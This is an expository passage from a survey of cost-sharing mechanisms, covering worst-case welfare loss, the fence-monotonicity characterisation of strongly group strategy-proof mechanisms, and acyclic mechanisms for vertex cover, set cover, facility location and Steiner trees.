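To find a mechanism's worst-case ratio, it is therefore enough to find α. For Shapley shares with submodular costs, the sum is the same for every order. In a random order, the agent in position j pays on average 1/j of the cost of serving the first j agents, which is at most C(S)/j. These average payments add up to at most Hₖ × C(S), so the Shapley mechanism's social cost is at most Hₖ times the minimum, where k is the number of agents in the best set.

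No other cross-monotonic scheme that covers the cost can guarantee a better ratio for all submodular costs. If n agents share a good that costs 1, averaging over random orders, as in the village, shows that at least one order gives a sum of Hₙ or more, however the scheme divides the cost.

Brenner and Schäfer extend this argument in *Cost Sharing Methods for Makespan and Completion Time Scheduling*, showing that a logarithmic loss is unavoidable whenever serving part of some large group of agents costs nearly as much as serving the whole group. This condition covers cases of facility location, spanning trees, rent-or-buy problems and parallel machine scheduling.

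### Facility location

Roughgarden and Sundararajan prove that the ghost shares of Pál and Tardos are also Hₖ-summable. They first show that moving a home further from a facility never lowers anyone's share. The worst case therefore consists of separate clusters, each with its own facility.

In a cluster whose facility costs f to open, the home that joins in position j pays at most

*its own distance + (f + the distances of the homes already there)/j*

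Summing over k homes counts the opening cost Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times and each distance at most Hₖ times, so the total is at most Hₖ times the cost of the cluster.

The mechanism's social cost is at most (Hₖ + 3) times the minimum. The 3 arises because the mechanism may recover only a third of its cost. Any cross-monotonic scheme that recovers a fixed fraction of the cost must have a logarithmic loss, because homes right next to a single facility share its opening cost just as agents share a good that costs 1.

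### Steiner trees

For Steiner trees, the worst-case ratio grows with the square of the logarithm. Roughgarden and Sundararajan give an example in which homes join along a straight road of length 1 that starts at the root. With 16 homes, the first four join at the far end, the next four at the midpoint, and then four at each quarter point, starting with the one nearer the root.

Under the full Jain–Vazirani shares, the four homes at the far end pay 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 as they join. The homes at the midpoint pay half as much as those at the far end, because they are 1/2 away from the root. The homes at the quarter points pay a quarter as much as those at the far end, but there are twice as many of them, so together they contribute the same total as the midpoint homes. The shares add up to H₄ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/2), or about 4.2, although the whole road costs only 1.

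With n homes, there are √n homes at each stop, and the provider keeps adding stops halfway between the existing ones. Each further round contributes as much as the midpoint did. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of n, and so does the amount each round contributes. If the homes' values are just below these payments, everyone drops out, and the ratio of the social cost to the minimum is approximately as follows:

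| Homes | Equal shares of a good that costs 1 | Jain–Vazirani shares along the road |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 256 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| 65,536 | 11.7 | 30.6 |

Other cross-monotonic schemes might charge the homes at some stops less, so Roughgarden and Sundararajan replace each stretch of road with many parallel routes, each with its own group of homes at the midpoint. A scheme cannot charge all these groups very little, because each extra group adds to the cost it must cover. On at least one route, the homes must pay at least a quarter of what they would pay in the example. Choosing such a route at every stage produces a road on which the sum still grows with the square of the logarithm. The same holds for schemes that recover any fixed fraction of the cost.

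They also prove that the Jain–Vazirani mechanism never does worse than this, up to a constant factor. For any order in which k homes join, they construct a tree in which earlier homes are closer to the root than the later ones that branch off from them. The tree costs at most about 4 log₂ k times as much as the cheapest network, and the Shapley shares on it add up to at most about ln k times its cost, which gives the two logarithms in the bound. Finally, they show that each home's Jain–Vazirani share is at most eight times its Shapley share on the tree, even though the two methods use different networks.

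The worst-case ratio grows at the same rate for rent-or-buy problems as for Steiner trees. It cannot grow more slowly, because Steiner trees are a special case. For the method that marks homes at random, Roughgarden and Sundararajan show that the renting part of a home's share is at most twice the buying part. The buying part is an average of Jain–Vazirani shares, so its sum grows no faster than the sum of those shares. The proof applies to the exact averages. Roughgarden and Sundararajan expected it to extend to the faster version by Gupta, Srinivasan and Tardos but had not checked.

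The mechanism for Steiner forests was harder to analyse because pairs can keep paying after their endpoints have met. In *Optimal Cost-Sharing Mechanisms for Steiner Forest Problems*, Chawla, Roughgarden and Sundararajan found examples in which these longer payment periods raise the sum above the Jain–Vazirani sum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of k. In the worst case, the sum still grows only with the square of the logarithm of k.

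### Charging less to serve more agents

A provider willing to run a deficit can reduce the welfare loss by lowering its prices, so fewer agents drop out. For submodular costs and n agents, Roughgarden and Sundararajan divide the Shapley shares by √Hₙ. The mechanism then recovers a fraction 1/√Hₙ of the cost, and its social cost is at most 2√Hₙ − 1 times the minimum. With 100 agents, it recovers 44% of the cost, and the worst-case ratio falls from 5.2 to about 3.6.

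Lower prices create a different inefficiency, because the mechanism may serve agents whose total value is less than the cost of serving them. Suppose the prices for some set of agents recover only a fraction 1/γ of its cost, and each agent's value equals their price. The mechanism serves all of them at the full cost, but leaving them out would have a social cost only 1/γ as large. The ratio of the mechanism's social cost to the optimal social cost is therefore at least γ.

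This limits how much the provider can gain by cutting prices further. For a good that costs 1, the ratio is also at least Hₙ/γ, because dividing the prices by γ divides the summability sum by at most γ. Since either γ or Hₙ/γ is at least √Hₙ, no Moulin mechanism can guarantee a ratio below √Hₙ, however little it collects. For Steiner trees, the same approach reduces the growth from the square of the logarithm to the logarithm.

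Poor cost recovery therefore always means poor worst-case efficiency. For vertex cover, the ratio that measures this inefficiency must grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of agents.

A scheme can recover costs well and still be inefficient. Brenner and Schäfer examine Bleischwitz and Monien's scheme for running jobs on identical machines. The cost is the time at which the last job finishes. With m machines, the scheme charges each job 1/m of its length. If the longest job exceeds the average load per machine, the jobs tied for longest also share the difference between their length and that average.

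This scheme recovers just over half the cost, which is the most that cross-monotonic prices can guarantee for this problem. Suppose 100 jobs with lengths of about 1 join 100 machines one at a time, each very slightly longer than the one before. Each new job is then the longest, so it pays the whole difference between its length and the average load. The first job pays about 1, the second 0.99, the third 0.98 and so on. These payments add up to about 50, although all the jobs together cost only 1. Brenner and Schäfer divide the difference among all jobs longer than the average load, so the sum grows only logarithmically with the number of jobs. Their scheme still recovers at least half the cost.

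### What individual truthfulness already rules out

Some of these losses would remain even if agents never colluded. Joan Feigenbaum and co-authors proved that, in the multicast problem with a fixed tree, no strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee both recovering a fixed fraction of the cost and achieving a fixed fraction of the maximum welfare. Birmpas, Markakis and Schäfer, in *Cost Sharing over Combinatorial Domains*, note that this holds even if the mechanism may collect more than the cost.

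To see why, suppose a single link costs 1 and leads to two users who each value the film at 1.01, and the mechanism guarantees at least half of the maximum welfare. Keep user 2's bid at 1.01 and let user 1's value vary. Serving user 2 alone gives a welfare of 0.01, while serving both gives 0.01 plus user 1's value. If that value exceeds 0.01, leaving user 1 out would achieve less than half of the maximum, so the mechanism must serve user 1.

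A strategy-proof mechanism charges user 1 a price that does not depend on their own bid, so this price can be at most 0.01. The same applies to user 2, so the two users together pay at most 0.02 towards a link that costs 1. If they valued the film at 1.001 instead, they would pay at most 0.002 in total. Guaranteeing a smaller fraction of the welfare would not help, because the users' values could be even closer to 1.

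Truthfulness also limits efficiency as measured by social cost. *Is Shapley Cost Sharing Optimal?* (Dobzinski, Mehta and colleagues, 2008) proves that for a good that costs 1, the worst-case ratio grows at least logarithmically under every truthful mechanism that roughly covers the cost. The result also covers randomized mechanisms that are truthful only on average. The journal version shows that equal sharing has the smallest worst-case loss of any truthful, deterministic and budget-balanced mechanism that treats equal agents equally.

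For this good, protecting against coalitions does not increase the worst-case welfare loss, because equal sharing is strongly group strategy-proof and no mechanism of this kind would do better by protecting only against individuals. In facility location, too, truthfulness alone accounts for the logarithmic growth in welfare loss, although the limit of 1/3 on cost recovery comes from cross-monotonicity.

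For Steiner trees, the result of Dobzinski and colleagues explains only one of the two logarithms. Roughgarden and Sundararajan's proof of the other covers only Moulin mechanisms, so a mechanism with weaker protection might avoid it. In set cover, most of the loss comes from the stronger protection. The worst-case social cost grows at least as fast as √k under every Moulin mechanism, but Roughgarden and Sundararajan show that a strategy-proof mechanism can keep the growth logarithmic.

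## The complete characterisation of strongly group strategy-proof cost sharing

Cross-monotonic prices always lead to a strongly group strategy-proof mechanism, but other prices sometimes do too. Take again the service that costs 1 for any one or two of three agents and 2 for all three. When all three take part, cross-monotonic prices recover at most 3/2. The following prices recover the full cost of every set:

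- an agent who gets the service alone pays 1;
- two agents pay 1/2 each;
- if all three get the service, agent 1 pays 1 and agents 2 and 3 pay 1/2 each.

Agent 1 pays more in the full group than in a pair, so these prices are not cross-monotonic. The mechanism that uses them considers every set of agents who could all afford their prices. From these sets it picks the one that gives agent 3 the largest net gain, and it breaks ties by agent 2's gain and then by agent 1's. If agent 3 values the service at 0.9, some of the outcomes are as follows:

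| Agent 1's value | Agent 2's value | Agents served | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 and 3 | 1/2 each |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 and 3 | 1/2 each |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 and 3 | 1/2 each |

When agent 2's value is 0.5, it is indifferent to being served. If agent 1's value is 0.8, the mechanism must leave agent 2 out. Otherwise agent 1 would face a price of 1 and go without, and agent 2 could help it by dropping out, at no loss to itself. If agent 1's value is 0.4, the mechanism must serve agent 2, because agent 3 would otherwise have to pay 1 on its own. Whether the mechanism should serve an indifferent agent therefore depends on what the others bid.

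Recovering the full cost violates the core constraints, which limit the total payment to 3/2 in this example. When all three agents are served, agents 1 and 2 together pay 3/2, although serving only those two would cost 1.

### Two prices and an order of precedence

Schoppmann, with Yvonne Bleischwitz, Burkhard Monien and Karsten Tiemann, developed a family of mechanisms that includes this one. They assume the cost depends only on how many agents get the service, and serving two groups together never costs more than serving them separately. The agents have a fixed order of precedence. In any served set, the scheme uses at most two different prices, and the agents with the lowest precedence pay the higher one.

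Adding an agent with lower precedence never raises the price of anyone above it. This is weaker than cross-monotonicity, because adding an agent with higher precedence may raise the prices of those below. In the example, agent 1 has the lowest precedence. It never affects what agents 2 and 3 pay when both are served, but its price doubles if it is served with them.

These mechanisms guarantee a cost recovery factor of 4/(√17 + 1), or about 78%, whereas Moulin mechanisms can guarantee only half for such costs. Computing the prices and the outcome takes time quadratic in the number of agents. Treating each job length separately extends the method to scheduling jobs of d different lengths on machines of different speeds, with a factor of about 0.78/d, compared with 1/(2d) for the best Moulin mechanism known at the time.

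The disadvantage is that agents with low precedence may go without the service even if they value it highly. In the table, agent 2 gets the service instead of agent 1 when agent 1 values it at 0.8 and agent 2 at 0.6. Schoppmann gives an example with identical jobs and identical machines in which the ratio of the social cost to its minimum grows in proportion to the number of agents. Moulin mechanisms can keep this growth logarithmic.

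A strongly group strategy-proof mechanism cannot always recover the full cost either. If the cost depends only on the number of agents served, a mechanism that does so exists for up to three agents. Schoppmann proves that with four agents, no such mechanism exists for some costs of this kind.

### Charging one home for everyone

A mechanism can also recover the full cost by charging a single agent for the whole group. With the three junction boxes, connecting one home costs 2, two homes 3 and all three 5. Suppose home 3 first chooses whether to pay 5 for everyone. If it declines, the mechanism drops it, and home 2 chooses whether to pay 3 for homes 1 and 2. If home 2 also declines, home 1 can connect alone for 2.

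No coalition can manipulate this mechanism as long as no home can refuse a free connection. A home that agrees to pay more than its connection is worth makes itself worse off. A home that turns down an acceptable price loses its connection, and the homes before it in the order were already connecting for free.

In 2005, Paolo Penna and Carmine Ventre developed polynomial-time mechanisms for Steiner trees that are exactly budget-balanced, meaning that the payments add up to the cost of the cheapest Steiner tree for the homes served. Finding the cheapest tree is NP-hard in general, but a mechanism that drops homes in a fixed order needs it only for one nested sequence of sets.

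If every point in the network is a home, this sequence can be easy to find. The procedure starts at the root and repeatedly links the home nearest to the tree built so far. At every step, the tree is the cheapest Steiner tree for the homes it contains. A detour through another home cannot make it cheaper, because the procedure would already have linked any home that could.

Schoppmann points out that the mechanisms of Penna and Ventre are strongly group strategy-proof only if agents cannot opt out. In the junction-box example, suppose homes 1 and 2 each value a connection at 1 and home 3 values one at 4. Home 3 will not pay 5, home 2 will not pay 3 and home 1 will not pay 2, so nobody connects. If home 1 could opt out and the mechanism applied the same rule to the other two, home 3 would pay 3 and home 2 would connect for free. Both would gain 1, and home 1 would lose nothing.

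### Semi-cross-monotonicity and two rules for ties

Immorlica, Mahdian and Mirrokni looked for conditions that the prices of every strongly group strategy-proof mechanism must meet. They found one that they called semi-cross-monotonicity. If one agent leaves a served set, the prices of the remaining agents may rise or fall, but one agent's price cannot rise while another's falls. In symbols, for every set S and every agent i in S, one of the following holds:

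- *ξ(j, S \ {i}) ≥ ξ(j, S) for every other agent j in S*
- *ξ(j, S \ {i}) ≤ ξ(j, S) for every other agent j in S*

If neither held, either way of treating agent i when it is indifferent would invite manipulation.

Semi-cross-monotonicity is necessary but not sufficient. Pountourakis, in slides for a talk on the complete characterisation, gives these prices for the sets that include agent 1:

| Agents served | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays | Agent 3 pays |
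|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | – |
| 1 and 2 | 20 | 10 | – |
| 1 and 3 | 20 | – | 20 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose agent 1 bids enough to guarantee service, agent 2 values the service at exactly 10 and agent 3 values it at 15. If the mechanism serves all three, agent 2 can opt out at no loss. Agent 3 would then have to pay 20, so it drops out too, and agent 1's price falls from 20 to 10. If the mechanism does not serve all three, agent 3 is not served. Agents 2 and 3 can then both bid high enough to guarantee service, which gives agent 3 a gain of 5 and leaves agent 2 no worse off. The agents can therefore manipulate the mechanism whichever outcome it selects.

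A different approach is to fix the treatment of indifferent agents in advance. Immorlica, Mahdian and Mirrokni showed that a strongly group strategy-proof mechanism that always serves indifferent agents must have cross-monotonic prices. Juarez (2013), in *Group strategyproof cost sharing*, studies this rule and its opposite, which never serves them. In the working-paper version, Juarez shows that the first rule leads to exactly the cross-monotonic mechanisms and recommends them whenever the designer wants symmetry. The second rule leads to a different class, which includes the congested-network mechanism that offers connections in a fixed order and turns away homes that bid exactly their price.

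The three-agent mechanism at the start of this section belongs to neither class, because it serves agent 2 at some ties but not others. A complete characterisation therefore cannot assume either rule.

### Fence monotonicity

*A complete characterization of group-strategyproof mechanisms of cost-sharing* (Pountourakis and Vidali, 2012) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for strong group strategy-proofness, a result first presented in 2010. The conditions cover every mechanism that meets the three basic requirements and allows agents to opt out. They assume nothing about the cost function, so they describe which prices are possible but not how much of the cost those prices recover.

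The conditions concern situations in which some agents are sure to get the service and others are sure not to. Let L be the agents who are sure to get it, and let U be a set that contains L and everyone else who might. The minimum payment of an agent i in U is the lowest price it pays in any outcome that fits this description:

*ξ∗(i, L, U) = the smallest ξ(i, S) over all sets S with L ⊆ S ⊆ U and i in S*

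A cost-sharing scheme satisfies fence monotonicity if three conditions hold for every L and U with L ⊆ U:

- **(a)** There is a set S with L ⊆ S ⊆ U in which every member pays its minimum, so that ξ(i, S) = ξ∗(i, L, U) for every i in S.
- **(b)** For every agent i in U but not in L, there is a set Sᵢ with L ⊆ Sᵢ ⊆ U that contains i and in which every member outside L pays its minimum, so that ξ(j, Sᵢ) = ξ∗(j, L, U) for every j in Sᵢ \ L.
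- **(c)** If an agent i pays less than its minimum in some smaller set C ⊂ U, so that ξ(i, C) < ξ∗(i, L, U), then some of the agents in L but not in C could join C at their own minimum. Formally, there is a non-empty set T ⊆ L \ C with ξ(j, C ∪ T) = ξ∗(j, L, U) for every j in T.

Part (a) generalises semi-cross-monotonicity, which is the case where U has just one more agent than L. Pountourakis and Vidali illustrate a violation with a table of prices for four agents. The rows that matter are those in which both agent 1 and agent 2 get the service:

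| Agents served | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays | Agent 3 pays | Agent 4 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 30 | 30 | – | – |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 20 | 30 | 30 | – |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 30 | 20 | – | 30 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Let L = {1, 2} and let U contain all four agents. Agents 1 and 2 each have a minimum price of 20, but no row charges both of them 20. Adding or removing agent 3 or agent 4 changes only one other agent's price at a time, so semi-cross-monotonicity does not rule out these rows.

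Suppose agents 1 and 2 bid enough to guarantee service, while agents 3 and 4 value service at exactly 30 and so gain nothing in any outcome. Whatever the mechanism does, agent 1 or agent 2 pays 30. If agent 1 pays 30, agent 4 can opt out and agent 3 can bid high enough to guarantee service. Agent 1's price then falls to 20, and nobody in the coalition loses. If agent 2 pays 30, agents 3 and 4 can swap roles.

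The earlier example of two homes sharing a line violates part (b). Each home paid 7 alone, but when both connected, home 1 paid 7.5 and home 2 paid 0.5. If L is empty and U contains both homes, home 2's minimum is 0.5. Home 2 pays this only when home 1 also connects, and home 1 then pays more than its minimum of 7. If part (b) also required the members of L to pay their minimum, only cross-monotonic schemes would satisfy it.

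The prices from Pountourakis's slides violate part (c). Let L = {1, 3} and let U contain all three agents. Agent 1's minimum price is 20 and agent 3's is 10. Agent 1 would pay only 10 if served alone, so part (c) requires that agent 3 could join agent 1 for 10. But when only those two get the service, agent 3 pays 20.

The name comes from this third condition. Agents who are willing to pay more than their minimum act as a fence, because the mechanism cannot exclude them to give somebody else a lower price.

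### Stable pairs and valid tie-breaking

Fence monotonicity restricts only the prices. To decide who gets the service, the mechanism looks for a pair of sets L ⊆ U that fits the bids. Pountourakis and Vidali call a pair stable if it meets three requirements:

1. Every agent in L bids more than its minimum: *bᵢ > ξ∗(i, L, U)*.
2. Every agent in U but not in L bids exactly its minimum: *bᵢ = ξ∗(i, L, U)*.
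3. Every non-empty group R of agents outside U includes someone who would not pay even the minimum for joining: *bᵢ < ξ∗(i, L, U ∪ R)* for some i in R.

The agents in L get the service and gain from it. Those in U but not in L are indifferent, and everyone else is not served. A tie-breaking rule is valid if it always selects a set S with L ⊆ S ⊆ U in which every member i pays ξ∗(i, L, U). Part (a) of fence monotonicity guarantees that such a set exists.

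A cost-sharing scheme can be the basis of a strongly group strategy-proof mechanism if and only if it satisfies fence monotonicity. A mechanism that uses such a scheme is strongly group strategy-proof if and only if it always finds a stable pair and breaks ties validly.

Every set of bids has exactly one stable pair. The prices and the bids therefore fix each agent's net gain, and the designer can choose only among valid sets between which every agent is indifferent. A Moulin mechanism is the special case in which prices are cross-monotonic and the mechanism serves everyone in U.

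For example, suppose agent 1 always pays 3 when served, while agent 2 pays 2 if served alone and 5 if served with agent 1. If both bid 4, the stable pair is L = U = {1}, because agent 1 bids more than its price of 3 and agent 2 bids less than the 5 it would pay to join. Agent 2 would rather be served alone for 2, but L = U = {2} is not stable because agent 1 is willing to join for 3.

If agent 1 bids 3 and agent 2 bids 4, the stable pair is L = {2} and U = {1, 2}. Agent 1 is now indifferent to being served, and agent 2's minimum price is 2. Agent 2 pays this price only if agent 1 is not served, so the tie-breaking rule must exclude agent 1. If the mechanism served agent 1, agent 2 would face a price of 5 and decline. Agent 1 could then opt out at no loss, and agent 2 would gain 2.

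If agent 2 bids only 1, it does not want the service at either price. The stable pair has an empty L and U = {1}, so agent 1 is indifferent and the mechanism can either serve it or not.

### Why every such mechanism meets the conditions

To prove that the conditions are necessary, Pountourakis and Vidali take an arbitrary strongly group strategy-proof mechanism and fix some of the agents' bids. The agents in L bid high enough to guarantee service, and those outside U bid negative amounts to stay out, so the mechanism must serve some set between L and U. The proof is by induction on the number of agents in U but not in L. If there are none, only one outcome is possible and all three parts hold automatically.

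For part (a), each of the remaining agents bids exactly its minimum, so its gain is zero in every outcome. Suppose some agent j in L pays more than its minimum. The earlier steps of the induction provide a set in which j and every member outside L pay their minimum. The indifferent agents can bring about this outcome without loss by bidding very high if they are in the set and opting out otherwise. The mechanism would then be open to manipulation, so it must charge everyone in L their minimum.

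To find the sets they need, Pountourakis and Vidali say that agent i "harms" agent j if making i's service certain raises j's minimum payment:

*ξ∗(j, L, U) < ξ∗(j, L ∪ {i}, U)*

Pountourakis and Vidali use part (c) from the earlier steps to show that this relation has no cycles, so some of the agents in U but not in L harm none of the others in that group. If k is such an agent, adding k to L leaves the others' minimums unchanged, and the earlier steps provide the set that part (b) requires for k. An agent who does harm others must harm at least one agent like k. Comparing three sets of bids for these two agents shows that the required set exists in this case too.

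The proof of part (c) first shows that if everyone in L bids more than their minimum and everyone outside U opts out, no served agent ever pays less than its minimum, whatever the other agents bid. Suppose serving only a set C would mean charging one of its members less than its minimum. Let the agents in C bid enough to guarantee service, let the rest of L bid slightly more than their minimum, and let everyone else opt out. The mechanism must serve C but cannot serve C alone, so it must also serve some of the others in L. These agents pay at least their minimum and at most their bids, so if their bids are close enough to the minimum, they must pay exactly the minimum, as part (c) requires.

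### Why the conditions are enough

For the other direction, suppose a coalition misreports successfully and the mechanism then serves a set S′. Let L and U be the stable pair for the true values. Every agent in S′ pays at most its true value, because agents outside the coalition bid honestly and a coalition member who paid more would be worse off than under honest bidding.

The misreport either brings in someone from outside U or gives some agent in U a price below its minimum. In both cases, stability and part (c) imply that some group T of agents in L but not in S′ could all join S′ for less than their values. With honest bids, everyone in T would have been served and gained, so the misreport makes them worse off. Therefore none of them belongs to the coalition, and their bids have not changed.

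The mechanism has therefore left out agents whose bids exceed what they would pay to join S′. That cannot happen if the mechanism found a stable pair for the new bids and broke ties validly, so the coalition cannot succeed.

This argument assumes that a stable pair exists. To prove that one always does, Pountourakis and Vidali start with bids high enough to guarantee everyone service, for which L and U both contain all the agents. They then extend the proof to bids in which more and more agents bid below that level. At each step, they use the fact that the mechanism resists coalitions wherever a stable pair exists.

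### Costs that no such mechanism can recover

Pountourakis and Vidali use their conditions to construct costs for three agents that no strongly group strategy-proof mechanism can recover well. The costs depend on a number x, which can be any number from 1 upwards:

| Agents served | Cost | Cost if x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| any one agent | x | 10 |
| 2 and 3 | x² + x | 110 |
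| 1, 2 and 3 | x³ + x² + x | 1,110 |

No mechanism of this kind can guarantee more than 1/x of the cost. Since x has no upper limit, the guaranteed fraction can be arbitrarily small.

The proof uses a consequence of parts (b) and (c). If agent i's presence in a set raises agent j's price, then j's presence in the same set has no effect on i's price. Suppose x = 10 and a mechanism always recovers more than a tenth of the cost without exceeding it. Agents 2 and 3 each pay at most 1 when paired with agent 1. In the full group, agents 2 and 3 cannot both raise each other's price, so at least one of them, say agent 2, still pays at most 1.

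First suppose agent 2 also pays at most 1 when paired with agent 3. Agent 2 must pay more than 1 alone, because the mechanism has to recover more than a tenth of 10. Agent 3's presence therefore lowers agent 2's price, so agent 2's presence cannot raise agent 3's price. Agent 3 pays at most 10 alone, so the pair pays at most 11, but the mechanism has to recover more than a tenth of 110, which is 11.

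Now suppose agent 2 pays more than 1 when paired with agent 3. Agent 3 then pays less than 109. When agent 1 joins them, agent 2's price falls, so by semi-cross-monotonicity agent 3's price cannot rise. Agent 2's presence cannot raise agent 1's price either, so agent 1 pays at most the 1 it could pay when paired with agent 3. The full group therefore pays less than 1 + 1 + 109 = 111, a tenth of 1,110.

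These costs are very different from those of an ordinary network. Serving agents 1 and 2 together costs less than serving either alone, whereas a provider could normally build the network for both and leave one unconnected. Serving all three costs 1,110, although agents 1 and 2 could be served for 1 and agent 3 separately for 10. In the Steiner tree and facility location problems, adding an agent never reduces the minimum cost, and serving two groups together never costs more than serving them separately. The result therefore sets no limit for those problems.

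### Edge covers, set covers and computing time

Immorlica and Pountourakis (2012), in *On Budget-Balanced Group-Strategyproof Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, applied the characterisation to specific problems. For edge cover, they constructed a mechanism that recovers the full cost and used the conditions of Pountourakis and Vidali to prove that it is strongly group strategy-proof. Cross-monotonic prices can guarantee to recover only half the cost. The three-agent service at the start of this section is a small edge cover problem, with three sites and a link available between each pair.

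They also found a set cover problem in which no strongly group strategy-proof mechanism can recover more than 18/19 of the cost, or about 95%. Full recovery can therefore be impossible even though set cover costs, unlike the three-agent costs above, never fall when an agent joins, and serving two groups together never costs more than serving them separately. Cross-monotonic prices can guarantee far less than this limit for set cover, with a fraction close to zero when there are many agents.

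For Steiner trees and facility location, the limits of 1/2 and 1/3 apply only to cross-monotonic prices. Pountourakis's open questions include finding limits for important problems like these and finding mechanisms that perform better.

Even with suitable prices, finding the outcome may take a long time. A Moulin mechanism's procedure may fail when prices can drop as agents leave. Checking every pair of sets L and U always works, but each agent can be in L, in U only or in neither, so there are 3ⁿ pairs for n agents, or about 3.5 billion for 20 agents.

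Pountourakis and Vidali showed that finding the stable pair is no harder than finding the outcome, provided the minimum payments are available. Given the outcome, L consists of the served agents who bid more than they pay. To find U, one starts with all the agents and repeatedly removes those outside L who bid less than their minimum payment for the current set, until nobody else has to leave. The remaining agents form U. Pountourakis and Vidali did not find a polynomial-time method for the general case or prove that none exists.

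## Weaker protection in exchange for better cost recovery

In vertex cover problems with n agents, cross-monotonic prices can guarantee to recover only about 1/∛n of the cost. A mechanism that is only weakly group strategy-proof can guarantee half. Mehta, Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2008) achieve this in *Beyond Moulin Mechanisms* with their acyclic mechanisms, which work like Moulin mechanisms except that agents receive their offers in a set order instead of all at once.

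### Making offers in order

Suppose four sites are in a row, and equipment costs 8 at site 1, 4 at site 2, 6 at site 3 and 8 at site 4. Agent A needs equipment at site 1 or 2, agent B at site 2 or 3, and agent C at site 3 or 4.

Mehta and colleagues take the prices from a standard primal-dual algorithm. Every agent's charge rises at rate 1 and counts in full towards both of the agent's sites. When the charges counted towards a site add up to its cost, the provider installs the equipment there, and the charges of the agents who can use it stop rising.

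If all three take part, A and B cover the cost of site 2 at time 2. B's charge of 2 also counts towards site 3, so C's charge has to reach 4 before the two cover the cost of 6 there. The same calculation for smaller groups gives these prices:

| Agents served | A pays | B pays | C pays | Total paid | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | – | 4 | 4 |
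| B and C | – | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| A and C | 4 | – | 6 | 10 | 10 |

The prices are not cross-monotonic, because C pays 4 if A takes part and only 3 if A does not. Suppose A, B and C value the service at 1, 5 and 3.5. A mechanism that offered all three prices at once and removed everyone who refused would remove both A and C in the first round. C could do better by bidding 4, because only A would then leave and C would get the service for 3.

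An acyclic mechanism avoids this with an offer function, which assigns each agent i in a set S an offer time τ(i, S). In this example, an agent's offer time is the moment its charge stops rising. A and B therefore receive their offers at time 2, before C. When A refuses, the mechanism drops A and starts a new round before making C an offer. B and C then each accept a price of 3. The mechanism stops once everyone who remains has accepted.

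The order must meet two conditions. An offer function is valid for a cost-sharing scheme ξ if, for every set S and every agent i in S:

- *ξ(i, S \ T) = ξ(i, S)* for every group T whose members all have later offer times than i;
- *ξ(i, S \ T) ≥ ξ(i, S)* for every group T of other agents whose offer times are the same as i's or later.

Agents with later offers therefore have no effect on i's price, and agents with simultaneous offers cannot lower it by leaving. Agents with earlier offers can raise or lower it, as A does with C. If all offers are simultaneous, the second condition is cross-monotonicity, and the result is a Moulin mechanism.

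### Why no coalition can benefit all its members

The proof first shows that the price offered to an agent never falls in later rounds. When agent i receives an offer, everyone with an earlier offer time has already accepted. Suppose some of those agents later left, and let j be the first to do so. Only agents with later offer times than j would have left before then, so j's price would not have changed and j would have no reason to refuse. Everyone who leaves after i's offer therefore had the same offer time as i or a later one, and by the second condition i's price cannot fall.

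If a coalition misreports and every member strictly gains, all of them must get the service. If honest bidding would also have kept them all in until the end, they accept every offer in both cases, so the outcome is the same and nobody gains.

Otherwise, let i be the first member to leave under honest bidding. Up to that point the misreport makes no difference, so the mechanism offers i the same price in both cases, and that price is above i's value. Under the misreport i accepts, and its later prices are at least as high. It therefore pays more than the service is worth to it, which contradicts the assumption that it gains.

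An indifferent agent can still help another by bidding falsely. Suppose A values the service at exactly 2, while B and C still value it at 5 and 3.5. With honest bids, A and B each accept a price of 2, and C refuses a price of 4. If A bids zero instead, B and C get the service for 3 each. C gains 0.5 and A loses nothing, but B, who is outside their coalition, pays 1 more.

A gives up the service to do this favour, which service-aware agents would refuse to do. Schoppmann proves that every acyclic mechanism is group strategy-proof against such agents, which is more protection than weak group strategy-proofness requires.

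### Higher cost recovery

The vertex cover prices always recover at least half the cost, because each charge counts towards only two sites and the provider installs equipment only where the charges cover it. Their total also never exceeds the minimum cost, because in the cheapest solution every agent has equipment at one or both of its sites, and the charges for a site never exceed its cost.

Mehta and colleagues point out that no polynomial-time mechanism can guarantee more than half if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns how hard some problems are to approximate. OpenAI released a proof of it in October 2026, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in "The Mathocalypse", so the limit now holds unless P = NP.

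In set cover problems, an agent may belong to many sets, and counting its charge towards all of them could leave most of the cost unpaid. Mehta and colleagues therefore use an earlier rule from Devanur, Mihail and Vazirani that counts only the charges of agents not yet covered. Each charge then goes towards only one set, so the charges cover the provider's whole cost. However, their total can exceed the minimum cost by a factor of up to Hₖ, the harmonic number for k agents, so the mechanism divides every charge by Hₖ.

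Here k is the number of potential agents, not the number who remain. If k counted only the remaining agents, an agent's price would change whenever someone with a later offer left, and the offer function would not be valid. With 10,000 agents, Hₖ is about 9.8, so the mechanism recovers at least 10% of the cost. In the earlier set cover example with that many agents, cross-monotonic prices recovered at most 2%.

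The same approach works better for facility location, where a refined version of the rule only has to divide the charges by 1.61. For Steiner trees, the acyclic mechanism of Mehta and colleagues has the same guarantees as the best Moulin mechanisms. In the table, the entries with roots and logarithms leave out constant factors:

| Problem | Cost recovery, any Moulin mechanism | Cost recovery, acyclic | Social cost ratio, any Moulin mechanism | Social cost ratio, acyclic |
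|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover | at most 1/∛k | at least 1/2 | at least ∛k | at most log k |
| Set cover | at most 1/√k | at least 1/log k | at least √k | at most log k |
| Facility location | at most 1/3 | at least 62% | at least log k | at most log k |
| Steiner tree | at most 1/2 | at least 1/2 | at least log² k | at most log² k |

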